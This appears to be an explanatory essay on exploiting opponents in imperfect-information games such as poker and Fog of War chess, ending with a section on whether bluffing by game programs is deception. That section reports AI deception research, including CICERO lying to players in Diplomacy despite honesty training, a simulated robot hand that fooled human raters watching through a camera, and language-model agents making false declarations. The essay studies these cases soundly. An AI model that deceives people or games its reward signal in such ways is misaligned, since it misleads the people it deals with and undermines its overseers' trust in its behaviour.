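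This program is exploitable, by 0.05 a round, but it is not exploitative. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* notes that strategies not designed to exploit anyone may still be exploitable, because exact equilibria can be too hard to compute. Jeary and Turrini use the standard term *ε-equilibrium* for a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

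An approximate strategy also gives a weaker guarantee. The program playing Ann is guaranteed 0.70 instead of 0.75, and Obscuro's half-pawn errors are probably larger relative to the stakes. Obscuro still avoids acting on false beliefs about its opponents because it doesn't model them, but it can be beaten.

### Traps in ordinary chess

Beginners playing White in ordinary chess often try to win in four moves by bringing the queen to h5 and a bishop to c4, where both attack the pawn on f7. If Black overlooks the threat, the queen takes the pawn and gives checkmate. A player who sees the threat can defend easily and gain time by attacking the exposed queen.

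White's plan is exploitative because Black can see the queen in ordinary chess, so the plan depends on Black playing badly. Obscuro's Qa4 ambush also threatens a quick win with an early queen move, but the fog can hide the queen from Black, and playing Qa4 occasionally helps White even against perfect play.

Ordinary chess has no equivalent of the equilibrium bluff. Perolat and colleagues explain that in a two-player zero-sum game where players take turns and see everything, a player can choose the move with the best equilibrium value without randomising. Mixing deliberately inferior moves with good ones gains nothing, because the opponent can judge each position for itself.

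A trap that fails against perfect play can still be a good choice against a fallible opponent. If a trap loses 0.3 pawns when the opponent spots it and gains 3 when the opponent doesn't, it is worth setting if the opponent misses it more than one time in 11. Some traps sacrifice nothing, because the move that sets them is also the best move on the board. An equilibrium player can make those moves against anyone and will gain when the opponent falls for the trap.

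Fog of War chess also has exploitative traps. Playing Qa4 in most games, as for_fog_of_war does, may work very well against opponents who guard the king too rarely. But in the rough model of that opening, a Black who always guarded the king would give up nothing.

### More than two players

Ann can rely on her 0.75 because the betting game has two players and one wins what the other loses. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) explains that with three or more players, or when players' interests partly coincide, different equilibria can be worth different amounts to a player, and following one of them guarantees nothing.

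Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails at the same time. A player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. One equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random with equal probability, which gives each player an average of 0. If Bob alone switches to heads every time, Ann still averages 0.

If Bob and Carol always show heads while Ann still chooses at random, she is the odd one out half the time. She loses 2 whenever that happens, an average loss of 1 a round. Bob and Carol need not have conspired or made a mistake, because all three players always showing heads is also an equilibrium. Each player is following an equilibrium strategy, but Ann's belongs to a different equilibrium from the others'. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a mismatch could not hurt Ann.

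To stop losing, Ann has to notice what the others are doing and show heads too. Equilibrium strategies can still succeed in games like this, as one did in the 2018 paper on a three-player game. But a player who ignores the opponents' habits no longer has a guaranteed result, which removes the main argument for ignoring them.

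## Exploiting a particular opponent at limited risk

To exploit Bob, Ann has to learn how he plays and decide how far to trust what she learns. In the betting game with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, bluffing with every weak hand raises her average payoff from 0.75 to 0.85 if he calls 30% of the time, but lowers it to 0.5 if he calls every bet.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), a paper on playing against known opponents in large games, defines a strategy's *gain* as how much more than the value of the game it earns against a model of the opponent, and calls a strategy *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε. Always bluffing has a gain of 0.1 against the timid Bob and is 0.25-safe, while Ann's equilibrium strategy has a gain of 0 and is 0-safe.

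### Learning an opponent's habits

The simplest model of Bob is a count of his calls and folds. A *Bayesian* model starts with a *prior*, a belief held before the first round about his strategy, and updates it after each observation. A common choice, the Dirichlet prior, works like a set of imaginary observations. Suppose Ann starts as if she had seen Bob call five bets and fold to five. If he then calls six of her next 20 bets, she estimates his calling frequency at (5 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 37%. If she had started with 50 imaginary calls and 50 imaginary folds, her estimate would be 47%.

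Ann is unsure how often Bob calls, and the frequencies she considers possible average 37%. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that she can choose a best response using only this average, because any strategy has the same expected payoff against the whole range of possible opponents as against their mean.

This makes the calculation much easier, but it also makes a best response independent of how sure Ann is of her estimate. She would bluff with every weak hand whether her estimate of 37% came from 20 rounds or 2,000. Even if the estimate were 49%, she would bluff every time, expecting to gain 0.005 a round and risking 0.25.

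Small errors in the model do little harm, as Ganzfried and Sun also show. If Bob calls 35% of the time instead of 30%, Ann earns 0.825 instead of 0.85 by always bluffing. Large errors are dangerous, and they can arise even if the opponent isn't trying to deceive anyone. A poker player who gets bad cards for an hour will look cautious, and may start to bluff more after noticing that everyone thinks so.

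### Folded hands stay hidden

Ann can count Bob's calls because he has no secrets in this game. Bob has a harder time counting Ann's bluffs because he sees her hand only if he calls. If he folds, he does not know whether her bet was a bluff.

Suppose Ann bets in 75% of rounds. She might be betting every strong hand and half of her weak ones, which is the equilibrium strategy, or every weak hand and half of her strong ones. In the second case, two thirds of her bets are bluffs, and Bob wins an average of 1 by calling. If he always folds, he can't tell these two strategies apart. He has to call some bets to find out, and if Ann never bluffs, he loses 1 on each of those calls.

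A Bayesian model can still learn from a fold. Suppose Bob knows that Ann bets all her strong hands, and at first considers every bluffing frequency equally likely, so his estimate is 1/2. She bets and he folds. He calculates that the bet had a one in three chance of being a bluff. If he had seen a bluff, his estimate would have risen to 2/3, and if he had seen a strong hand, it would have stayed at 1/2. His new estimate is the weighted average, 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9.

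After ten folds, anywhere from none to all ten of the bets could have been bluffs, and the model has to weigh all these possibilities. Earlier programs approximated the answer by sampling. Ganzfried and Sun gave the first exact method for games like this one, in which one player acts on private information and the other responds after seeing the action. They found that it ran quickly in a small game and did better than previous approaches, although the arithmetic can become unstable after many observations. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that the second player never sees the hidden card, even after calling. In real poker, players sometimes do see it, but they left a method for that case to future work.

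### How badly a best response can fail

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured what happens when a program relies completely on its model of an opponent. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. For each of seven poker programs, they typically recorded 5 million hands and counted how often the program chose each action in each kind of situation. If a situation never came up, they assumed the program would call. They then computed a best response to this model in a simplified version of the game that treats similar hands as the same.

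These results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The best response to A60, a very weak program, won 2,170 against it, while a program close to equilibrium won 93. But the best responses to the other six programs lost to A60, so a strategy tailored to one opponent could lose to a much worse one.

A best response won less even against an opponent that closely resembled the one it was designed to beat. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 beat S1239 by 106, but the best response to S1399 beat it by only 75.

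### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues address this by assuming that the model is right only some of the time. They modify the game so that, in each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play however they like. The program does not know which case applies. An equilibrium strategy for this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

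The betting game with a 30% caller shows how the method behaves (the numbers are not from the paper). If Ann bluffs with a fraction x of her weak hands, she averages 0.65 + 0.2x against the model. The free Bob chooses whichever reply is worst for her. If x is above 1/2, he calls every bet, and she averages 1 − 0.5x. Overall, she earns

p(0.65 + 0.2x) + (1 − p)(1 − 0.5x).

More bluffing helps only if 0.2p is greater than 0.5(1 − p), that is, if p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. When x is below 1/2, the free Bob folds to every bet, so more bluffing helps against both versions of him. Ann should therefore bluff with exactly half of her weak hands, as in equilibrium, if p is at most 5/7, and with all of them if p is higher.

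The threshold comes from Bob's overall calling rate. Ann's bluffs gain nothing if he calls half the time, whatever mixture of model and free play produces that rate. When p is 5/7, Bob can reach it only by calling every bet when he plays freely, since 5/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 = 1/2. When p is higher, his free play cannot make up for the model's low calling rate.

Exactly at the threshold, every bluffing frequency from a half to one is a restricted Nash response, so Ann can choose one that limits her risk. If she wants an exploitability of at most 0.1, she can bluff with 70% of her weak hands, which earns 0.79 against the timid Bob and guarantees 0.65 against anyone.

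Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less does better against the model than the restricted Nash response. Such a strategy would earn more when Bob had to follow the model, and at least as much when he was free to play his best response, so it would also do better in the modified game. That is impossible, because the restricted Nash response is already the best strategy in that game.

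In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed choosing the best strategy within a safety limit, but the calculation was too slow for anything much larger than rock-paper-scissors. A restricted Nash response is easier to find, because existing methods for computing equilibria also work on the modified game. For hold'em, computing each response took less than a day.

### Giving up a little profit for a lot of safety

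In the betting game, every 0.01 that Ann gains by exploiting Bob raises her own exploitability by 0.025. The trade-off was much better in Hold'em. As Johanson and colleagues raised p, the program's gain rose quickly at first while its exploitability rose slowly. A little more gain brought a large increase in exploitability only when p was close to 1.

They chose p for each opponent so that the exploitability in the simplified game was about 100. The table compares the two kinds of strategy in the full game against four of the seven opponents. The "worst" columns give each strategy's worst result against any of the other six programs or the near-equilibrium one.

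| Intended opponent | Near-equilibrium program wins | Best response wins | Worst | Restricted response wins | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |

The restricted responses won less than half of the possible profit against the weak programs A60 and A80, but still several times as much as the near-equilibrium program won. Against S1399, they won almost all of the possible profit.

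Johanson and colleagues also tested whether restricted responses help against unfamiliar opponents. They gave one program four restricted responses, each designed for a different opponent, and let it favour whichever was winning. A second program had four best responses instead. Both programs played matches of 1,000 hands against the four intended opponents and against Bluffbot and Monash, two competition programs that other people had written.

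Both programs beat the intended opponents by more, on average, than the near-equilibrium program did, but the one with best responses did so only because of its results against A80. It did poorly against two unfamiliar opponents, Bluffbot and Monash, while the one with restricted responses beat both by more than the near-equilibrium program did. The restricted responses apparently exploited mistakes that many programs make, though two opponents are a small sample.

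Ganzfried and Sun think the method is too pessimistic because it assumes that, when the model is wrong, the opponent plays the most damaging reply possible. If Ann is fairly confident in her model, they argue, she should prepare for a Bob who differs from it slightly, perhaps by calling 40% of the time instead of 30%. In the betting game, she could then always bluff. Their approach is reasonable if Bob has stable habits, but not if he is only pretending to be timid.

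### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response limits how much Ann can lose in each round, but she can lose that much in every round. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter requirement, that Ann average at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever Bob does. The paper proves that a program can meet this requirement and still exploit some opponents, which Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured was impossible.

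Their solution uses *gifts*, which are mistakes that make an opponent do worse against an equilibrium strategy. Ann can keep a running total of what she has gained from Bob's gifts and risk no more than that.

Suppose that in the coin game, Bob may also say "neither", which always counts as a wrong guess. Ann suspects that he prefers "left" to "right", but her total is 0, so she must keep choosing between her hands at random. Then Bob says "neither" and she wins 1. Since the value of the game is 0, her total rises to 1. She can now put the coin in her right hand with certainty, a strategy with an exploitability of 1. If Bob says "left", she wins another 1 and her total rises to 2. If he says "right", she loses 1, her total returns to 0, and she goes back to mixing evenly.

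Ann has to leave luck out of her total. Suppose she chooses a hand at random and Bob wrongly says "left". She wins 1, but she was equally likely to lose 1, so she earned nothing on average against that guess and the total stays the same. If she gambled with lucky winnings, she would lose on average, because she couldn't recover her losses from unlucky rounds.

Jeary and Turrini describe how Ganzfried and Sandholm turned this idea into several algorithms. One always plays the most profitable strategy whose exploitability is within the current total. Another plays a full best response, but only once the total covers that response's exploitability. Both need a model of the opponent to choose what to exploit, but if the model is wrong, they can lose only what the opponent has already given away.

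Under this rule, Ann can never exploit the 30% caller in the betting game. His timidity is not a gift, so her total stays at 0 however long they play, and she has to keep bluffing with half of her weak hands. She gives up 0.1 a round, but she can never average less than 0.75.

Most games offer more chances. In Kuhn's three-card poker, an opponent who calls a bet with the 1 gives up money for nothing. The player can risk the winnings from this gift to exploit a mistake that is not a gift, such as calling too rarely with the 2. An opponent who makes only mistakes of the second kind is safe from this method.

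Gifts can also improve the play of a program that doesn't model its opponent, such as Libratus, the first program to beat top humans at two-player no-limit hold'em. Kroer and Sandholm explain that Libratus worked out how much an opponent must have lost through earlier mistakes in a hand. When it recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand, it could safely give that amount back, which left it more strategies to choose from.

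### When the program's own strategy is imperfect

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, but in large games programs have only approximate ones. Jeary and Turrini adapt the rule by setting the break-even point at the worst result the program's usual strategy could produce, instead of at the value of the game. They call a program *prime-safe* if it never averages less than this worst result.

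The program from the previous section, which plays Ann and mistakenly bluffs with 60% of its weak hands, is guaranteed 0.70 a round instead of 0.75. It earns 0.70 on average if Bob calls and 0.80 if he folds, so each fold adds 0.10 to its total. Bluffing with every weak hand guarantees only 0.50, which is 0.20 below the program's usual minimum, so after two folds it can risk doing this for one round. If Bob folds again, the total grows by 0.30, and if he calls, it returns to 0.

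An imperfect program can therefore profit from the 30% caller, even though a perfect player gains nothing from this opponent. The imperfect program's usual strategy guarantees an average of only 0.70, so it can take risks that a perfect player would not. If Bob folds twice and then calls, the program averages (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.50)/3 = 0.70, which equals that guarantee.

Jeary and Turrini report that their adapted algorithms performed well in simplified forms of poker. The version they describe in detail relies on the opponent's cards being shown at the end of each hand, so folded hands are a problem here too. In a large game, the guarantee may also be hard to calculate, because it depends on the program's worst possible result.

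### Opponents who look only a few moves ahead

Instead of counting an opponent's actions, a program can assume that the opponent reasons sensibly but not very far ahead. Kroer and Sandholm study a player who looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores each position reached, and chooses the move with the best average score. This player knows how likely the other side is to make each move, but hidden information can leave them unsure of the current position. Their rival can analyse the whole game and knows in advance how the player will score each position.

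The rival's problem is to choose a strategy that leads the short-sighted player into bad decisions. It is easy to solve, in the sense that the time needed grows manageably with the size of the game, if three things are true:

- The short-sighted player can see the whole position.
- They look only one move ahead.
- They settle ties between equally good moves by a fixed rule, or in whatever way hurts the rival most.

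If any of these fails, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Oddly, the problem is harder when ties go in the rival's favour than when they go against it. When ties go against the rival, the short-sighted player's choice among tied moves is an ordinary zero-sum game, which can be solved efficiently. When ties go in the rival's favour, even guaranteeing more than seven eighths of the best possible result is NP-hard.

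In poker, a short-sighted player can be exploited even if its scores are accurate, whereas a chess player who knew the true value of every position one move ahead would be safe. Kroer and Sandholm tested short-sighted players in Kuhn poker by scoring each position at exactly its equilibrium value. A second player who looked two moves ahead still achieved the value of the game, but one who looked a single move ahead did not, even though ties went against the rival.

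The betting game shows how an exact score can mislead a player when the opponent stops playing the strategy it was based on (this example is simpler than theirs). Suppose Ann looks one move ahead. In equilibrium, Bob calls half the time, so bluffing with a weak hand is worth 0, the same as checking. If Ann settles the tie by checking, Bob can stop calling altogether. Her bluffs would then win 1 every time, but she still scores them at 0, so she keeps checking and averages 0.5 instead of 0.75.

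The rival's winnings in Kuhn poker rose steadily as Kroer and Sandholm added random noise to the scores. In KJ, a slightly larger game with two kings, two jacks and two rounds of betting, looking two moves ahead was much better than looking one move ahead when the scores were accurate, but hardly better when they were very noisy.

These results come from tiny games. KJ has 199 positions in its game tree, and the same method failed to solve a poker game with 1,935 positions within two hours. The rival must also know the opponent's scores, and may become exploitable if it gets them wrong. Kroer and Sandholm later extended the model to uncertain scores.

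Programs that cannot search to the end of a game have the same weakness as the short-sighted Ann. Pluribus, a multiplayer poker program, addresses this by letting each player choose among several strategies for the rest of the game once the search reaches its limit, so a position's score can change when an opponent changes plans.

### AlphaExploitem against familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Some recent programs learn how to adapt to an opponent instead of following a rule. In AlphaExploitem, by Murgoci and colleagues, one part of the neural network summarises each earlier hand against the same opponent, and another compares the summaries. The program trained against strong and weak past versions of itself and a set of flawed opponents with fixed habits.

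In Kuhn poker, it exploited opponents from its training much better than unfamiliar ones. The results were more encouraging in Leduc hold'em, a larger game with six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Each player gets a private card, a round of betting follows, and then the dealer turns up a shared card before a second round. Murgoci and colleagues tested the program against eight opponents from its training and 12 new ones. These are average winnings per hand, and the last column averages the most that any strategy could win from each opponent:

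| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem without the record | AlphaExploitem with the record | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Twelve new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

When it could see the record, the program took 72% of the available profit from the familiar opponents and 60% from the new ones. Hiding the record cut its winnings by about half in both cases, so much of the profit came from adapting. But the new opponents were variations on the same few styles, such as a slightly less aggressive version of a player who raises nearly every time, so the test is weak evidence of how the program would do against opponents with quite different faults.

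Murgoci and colleagues played AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium strategy, and in Leduc it came close to breaking even. This is a weak test of safety, and they did not measure how exploitable AlphaExploitem is. In the betting game, an equilibrium Bob holds Ann to 0.75 however often she bluffs, so a match against him would not show how much she could lose to an opponent who tried to exploit her.

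### StratFormer and opponents who give no gifts

*StratFormer* describes a program of the same name that also plays Leduc hold'em. It tracks how often an opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. In the first phase of training, it played an equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponents' actions. In the second, it learned to imitate a blend of the equilibrium strategy and a best response to each opponent.

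The weight on the equilibrium strategy fell steadily from 35% for a perfect opponent to zero for opponents with an exploitability of 0.40 or more, so StratFormer learned to abandon equilibrium play against the weakest opponents. This weighting depends on how much the opponent could still lose, unlike Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, which uses what the opponent has already given away.

The 12 test opponents were new to the program. They had six kinds of bad habit, such as calling or raising too much, each in a moderate and a strong form. Each opponent played an equilibrium strategy that had been altered only in situations where it mixes between actions. Like the 30% caller, they chose only moves that an equilibrium player might also make, so they gave no gifts. The equilibrium strategy came close to breaking even against all 12, and a program that followed Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would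 have gained nothing.

StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did on the same cards (a big blind is a standard unit of betting). It did better than the equilibrium strategy against eight of the 12. These are some of the individual results:

| Opponent | Opponent's exploitability | StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Raises far too much | 1.26 | +0.821 |
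| Raises too much | 0.46 | +0.173 |
| Calls far too much | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Calls too much | 0.23 | −0.171 |

Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from the opponent who raised far too much. The average gain against the other 11 was only 0.04. The loss to the moderate caller suggests that StratFormer bluffed too much against someone who seldom folds, and that a program can recognise a habit without responding to it correctly.

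StratFormer did 0.05 worse against the equilibrium strategy than a copy of that strategy would have. A version trained without the separate phases, and with no weight on equilibrium play, gained about as much from weak opponents but lost twice as much to the equilibrium strategy. A version that always gave equilibrium play a weight of 50% was safer but did not exploit any opponent. As with AlphaExploitem, these results do not measure the program's exploitability, which could be much larger than 0.05.

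They also don't show how it would fare against an opponent who adapts. All 12 opponents had fixed strategies, and the paper leaves opponents who change strategy during a match to future work. Only one of AlphaExploitem's opponents switched styles, and it did so on a schedule, not in response to the program's play.

An opponent could deliberately raise far too much until StratFormer adopted its most exploitative strategy, then switch to a best response. The opponent would lose about 0.8 a hand once StratFormer had adapted to the raising, so it would gain overall only if StratFormer were slow to adapt again after the switch. An opponent has no reason to try this against a program that ignores opponents' habits, as Ataraxos does.

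## Whether bluffing is deception

There is a short argument that a bluffing program deceives its opponents:

1. To deceive people is to cause them to hold a false belief in order to gain something.
2. A bluff succeeds by causing the opponent to believe, falsely, that the player is strong.
3. So a program that bluffs successfully deceives its opponent.

The first premise leaves out intent, which many people think deception requires, and the second is false for some bluffs. Both still sound like common sense, and some writers on AI risk accept the conclusion. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways AI systems can cause harm, lists bluffing as deceptive behaviour that may appear whenever it is good strategy.

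### What the opponent comes to believe

In the betting game with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, Bob's beliefs are right on average. When Ann bluffs and he folds, he knows that a third of her bets are bluffs, so he has not concluded that she is strong.

Her bluffs still mislead him a little. A bet raises his estimate of the chance that she is strong from 1/2 to 2/3, which is further from the truth if she is bluffing. But when she bets with a strong hand, his estimate moves towards the truth, and her checks reveal her hand completely. He ends up better informed in six of eight typical rounds and worse informed in the other two.

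Some bluffs don't change what the opponent believes. In the toy model of the bishop capture, suppose the queen protects the bishop half the time and White always captures. Black then learns nothing about the queen from the capture, still thinks there is an even chance that she protects the bishop, and leaves the bishop alone. Half of these captures are successful bluffs, but they don't give Black a false belief about the queen.

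The second premise can still be defended if "believes that the player is strong" means only "acts as if the player were strong". One of the main definitions of deception in AI research uses belief in roughly this way.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception in *AI Deception* as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. They ask instead whether it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human, because the resulting false beliefs can do harm whatever is going on inside the system.

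Their examples include Pluribus, a poker program that got human professionals to fold by making a large bet without the best hand. Another is a simulated robot hand trained on human approval to grasp a ball. It instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball, and it did not need to know that anyone was watching to learn this.

A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes a similar approach and bases its definition on the study of animal signals. Biologists can call a hoverfly's wasp-like stripes deceptive without assuming that the fly intends to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts the broad definition for classifying risks but considers it too coarse for explaining behaviour. For example, a language model may repeat a common misconception only because its training made that sentence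 likely.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. One player deceives another about some claim if three things are true:

- The first player intentionally causes the second player's decision.
- The second player believes the claim, and it is false.
- The first player does not believe it.

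Belief and intention are both defined here by behaviour. Players believe a claim if they act as though they had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently if they had seen that it was false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that a player adopted a policy in order to bring about an outcome if the player would be content with a different policy were that outcome guaranteed. This test excludes misleading someone by accident.

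Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong 90% of the time and can stand firm or retreat. An attacker sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for standing firm if strong or retreating if weak.

In equilibrium, the defender always stands firm, and the attacker attacks only after a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 points by standing firm and 1 by retreating. If the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender would prefer to retreat, so it stands firm to prevent the attack. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong, so the weak defender has deceived it.

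The attacker in this game knows the defender's strategy and is right to hold back nine times in ten. Sahbane and colleagues therefore count an equilibrium bluff as deception even against a perfectly rational opponent.

But treating action as belief has odd results. Suppose the queen protects the bishop 40% of the time and White always captures. Black should still leave the bishop alone, and would take it if it were visibly unprotected. By the behavioural definition, Black believes that the queen protects the bishop, even though Black would say, if asked, that it probably doesn't. Black is guarding against a risk, as people do when they insure their houses without being convinced that there will be a fire.

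### Two bluffs under both definitions

The Pluribus bluff easily meets the broad definition. The other players folded better cards, and Pluribus was trained to win chips rather than to inform anyone.

Whether bluffing meets the narrow definition depends on intention, which is easier to examine in Ann's game. If Bob were certain to give up the pot whether or not she bet, she would be just as happy to check a weak hand, which suggests that she bluffs to make him give it up. But if he were certain to fold only when she bet, she would still have to bet to collect the pot. The test would then give the opposite answer, so its result depends on which outcome is guaranteed.

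In equilibrium, Bob calls half the time and a bluff earns Ann no more than a check. The chance that he folds therefore gives her no reason to prefer bluffing. In the long run, she bluffs so that he will keep calling her strong bets. This gives her a reason to keep him uncertain, which is different from wanting him to be wrong. The defender in the war game has a clearer motive because standing firm is strictly better than retreating.

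DeepNash used a Scout to chase an 8 as if the Scout were the 10. This fits the second premise better than most poker bluffs do, because the human opponent concluded that the Scout was probably the 10. But such chases would count as *systematic* deception only if DeepNash made them regularly, and one game chosen as an illustration cannot show that.

To test whether DeepNash chased the 8 in order to deceive, a researcher could fix the opponent's replies in advance and see whether the program still chased it. If it did, the chase might have served another purpose, such as gaining space or learning about the enemy's pieces. Perolat and colleagues speak of deception only from a human observer's point of view.

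### Programs that have no theory of the opponent's mind

Some people would say that a program can't deceive anyone if it has no idea that other players have beliefs. Regret matching just adds up what each action would have earned, and DeepNash's network turns a board position into probabilities for moves. Bluffing evidently doesn't require a complex mechanism. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) found that a regret-based program and a DQN, which is a general-purpose reinforcement learner, both bluffed in that small game, although the DQN bluffed more cautiously.

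Park and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that their definition doesn't require the program to have beliefs. The second draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. On one version, a system has a belief or desire if attributing it is the best way to explain the system's behaviour. Other philosophers also require the right kind of internal representations, so the second reply will not persuade everyone.

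A better reason to connect these bluffs with deception is that they exist only because of what the opponent can't see. If Ann's program trained against an opponent who could see its cards, its bluffs would lose and it would stop making them. Training therefore produced the bluffs because of their effect on an opponent who can't see the cards, even if the finished program doesn't represent that effect. Similarly, the hoverfly evolved stripes because they make predators mistake it for a wasp.

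*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* proposes looking for intent in an algorithm's design by asking whether the algorithm was structured to cause a particular outcome. DeepNash's designers wanted a program that won at Stratego, so by this standard winning was intended and misleading the opponent was a by-product.

### Permission, and the difference between a bet and a claim

A bluff can mislead poker players even though they agreed to a game in which everyone may bluff. Their agreement makes it seem unfair to accuse a bluffer of deceit, but it only affects whether the bluff wrongs anyone. Magicians also deceive people who have bought tickets and fully consent to it. Neither definition mentions permission, nor does the first premise.

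A more important difference is that a player who bets makes no statement. On the traditional definition, which Park and colleagues cite, lying is saying something you believe is false so that the listener will believe it. Ann's bet cannot be a lie because it isn't a claim about her cards. In the card game Bluff, by contrast, players put cards face down and say what rank they are. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in language models, uses that game because a deceptive play there is a specific false statement that the program can check.

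Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, depends on what players tell each other. Meta's program CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England it would help defend the North Sea. The rules allow this, but Meta had tried to train CICERO to be largely honest. Park and colleagues' most serious complaint is that this training failed. That complaint does not apply to Pluribus, because nobody tried to stop it from bluffing.

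Withholding permission to lie does not reliably stop language models from making false statements. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents run by language models declared what they would do next turn. When the agents were not permitted to lie, 44% of these declarations were false, compared with 65% when they were permitted to. Most of the increase came from agents that announced one target and attacked another. A declaration counted as false if it did not match the agent's next action, so the count could include some agents that honestly changed their minds.

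### Opponents with a coarse picture of the player

Economists draw the line differently. In most of game theory, players know each other's strategies, so they can't be wrong about how someone plays. Suppose Ann announces, before hiding the coin, that she will put it in her left hand. If Bob knows that she wants to win, he ignores the announcement, because she would say it wherever she meant to put the coin. If he is naive enough to believe her, she can use her right hand and win every time.

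Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) studies this kind of lie, starting from the Allies' pretence in 1944 that they would invade France at Calais instead of Normandy. His players may be fully rational or follow simple rules, such as always believing what they hear. In some cases the rational players exploit the naive ones with false messages, but in others they randomize their choices, which protects everyone, including the naive. Sending a false message doesn't itself change a player's payoff in his model, but lies can work because some people might believe them.

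In *A Theory of Deception* (2010), David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel model players who know how an opponent behaves on average across several situations, but not how that behaviour varies from one situation to another. These players can draw false conclusions even though what they know is true and they reason sensibly from it.

The betting game can illustrate this, though the example is not from the paper. Suppose two of every three rounds have a pot of 1, the third has a pot of 10, and bets always equal the pot. With a weak hand, Ann never bluffs for the small pots and always bluffs for the large one. In the two small-pot rounds, she bets only her strong hands, which is one bet on average. In the large-pot round she always bets, and half of those bets are bluffs. A quarter of all her bets are therefore bluffs.

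Bob knows this overall figure but doesn't separate large pots from small ones. Calling is profitable only if more than a third of bets are bluffs, so he always folds. Ann wins 10 from the large pot and an average of 0.5 from each small one, for a total of 11. Equilibrium play would earn her three quarters of each pot, a total of 9. If Bob knew that half of her large bets were bluffs, he would call them and win 5 on average each time.

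Ordinary bluffing profits from an opponent's uncertainty about the player's cards, which is an information advantage. A player can also mislead an opponent about how she tends to play and profit from his mistake, which is exploitative play. He could avoid the second kind of loss by learning more about how she plays, but not the first. An equilibrium bluff against an opponent who knows the player's strategy is deception if the word means getting someone to act as though a false claim about the hidden cards were true, but not if it means profiting from someone's mistaken beliefs about how the player plays. The first meaning seems closer to how card players talk, but the second describes something more worrying, because a person can be its victim without knowing what game they are in.

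### Stated beliefs in Regent Chess

Unlike DeepNash, which can't explain why it chased its opponent's 8 in Stratego, a language model can state its beliefs and explain its moves. Its statements might settle some questions about intent, but only if they match what it does.

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models' beliefs in Regent Chess, a variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king is royal at first. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer royal status to any other piece, and can do so again 15 moves later. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was, and the software recorded its actual location.

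Joshi looked at captures of pieces that the model thought were at least 50% likely to be royal. If those probabilities were accurate, at least half of these captures should have taken the royal piece:

| Model | Confident captures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a higher output limit | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 |

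Flash-Lite did badly in two batches of games, with no correct captures out of 22 in the first and one out of 40 in the second. The other samples are too small to rank most of the models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's four out of eight is consistent with accurate probabilities. Flash-Lite was also the worst of 15 models in a separate test of confidence, so it isn't typical.

The royal piece was very hard to find because the opponent, a simple program, moved royal status between its pieces at nearly random times. No method Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker, reliably did better than treating every piece as equally likely to be royal. Flash-Lite's error was therefore being too confident, rather than failing to find the piece.

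Its moves also had little to do with its stated beliefs. In 67 of 91 captures where it had named at least two possible royal pieces, it took a piece it had not named. This can be rational, since capturing an ordinary piece is often good chess. In one game, it gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the royal piece, took a piece on a third square for tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal.

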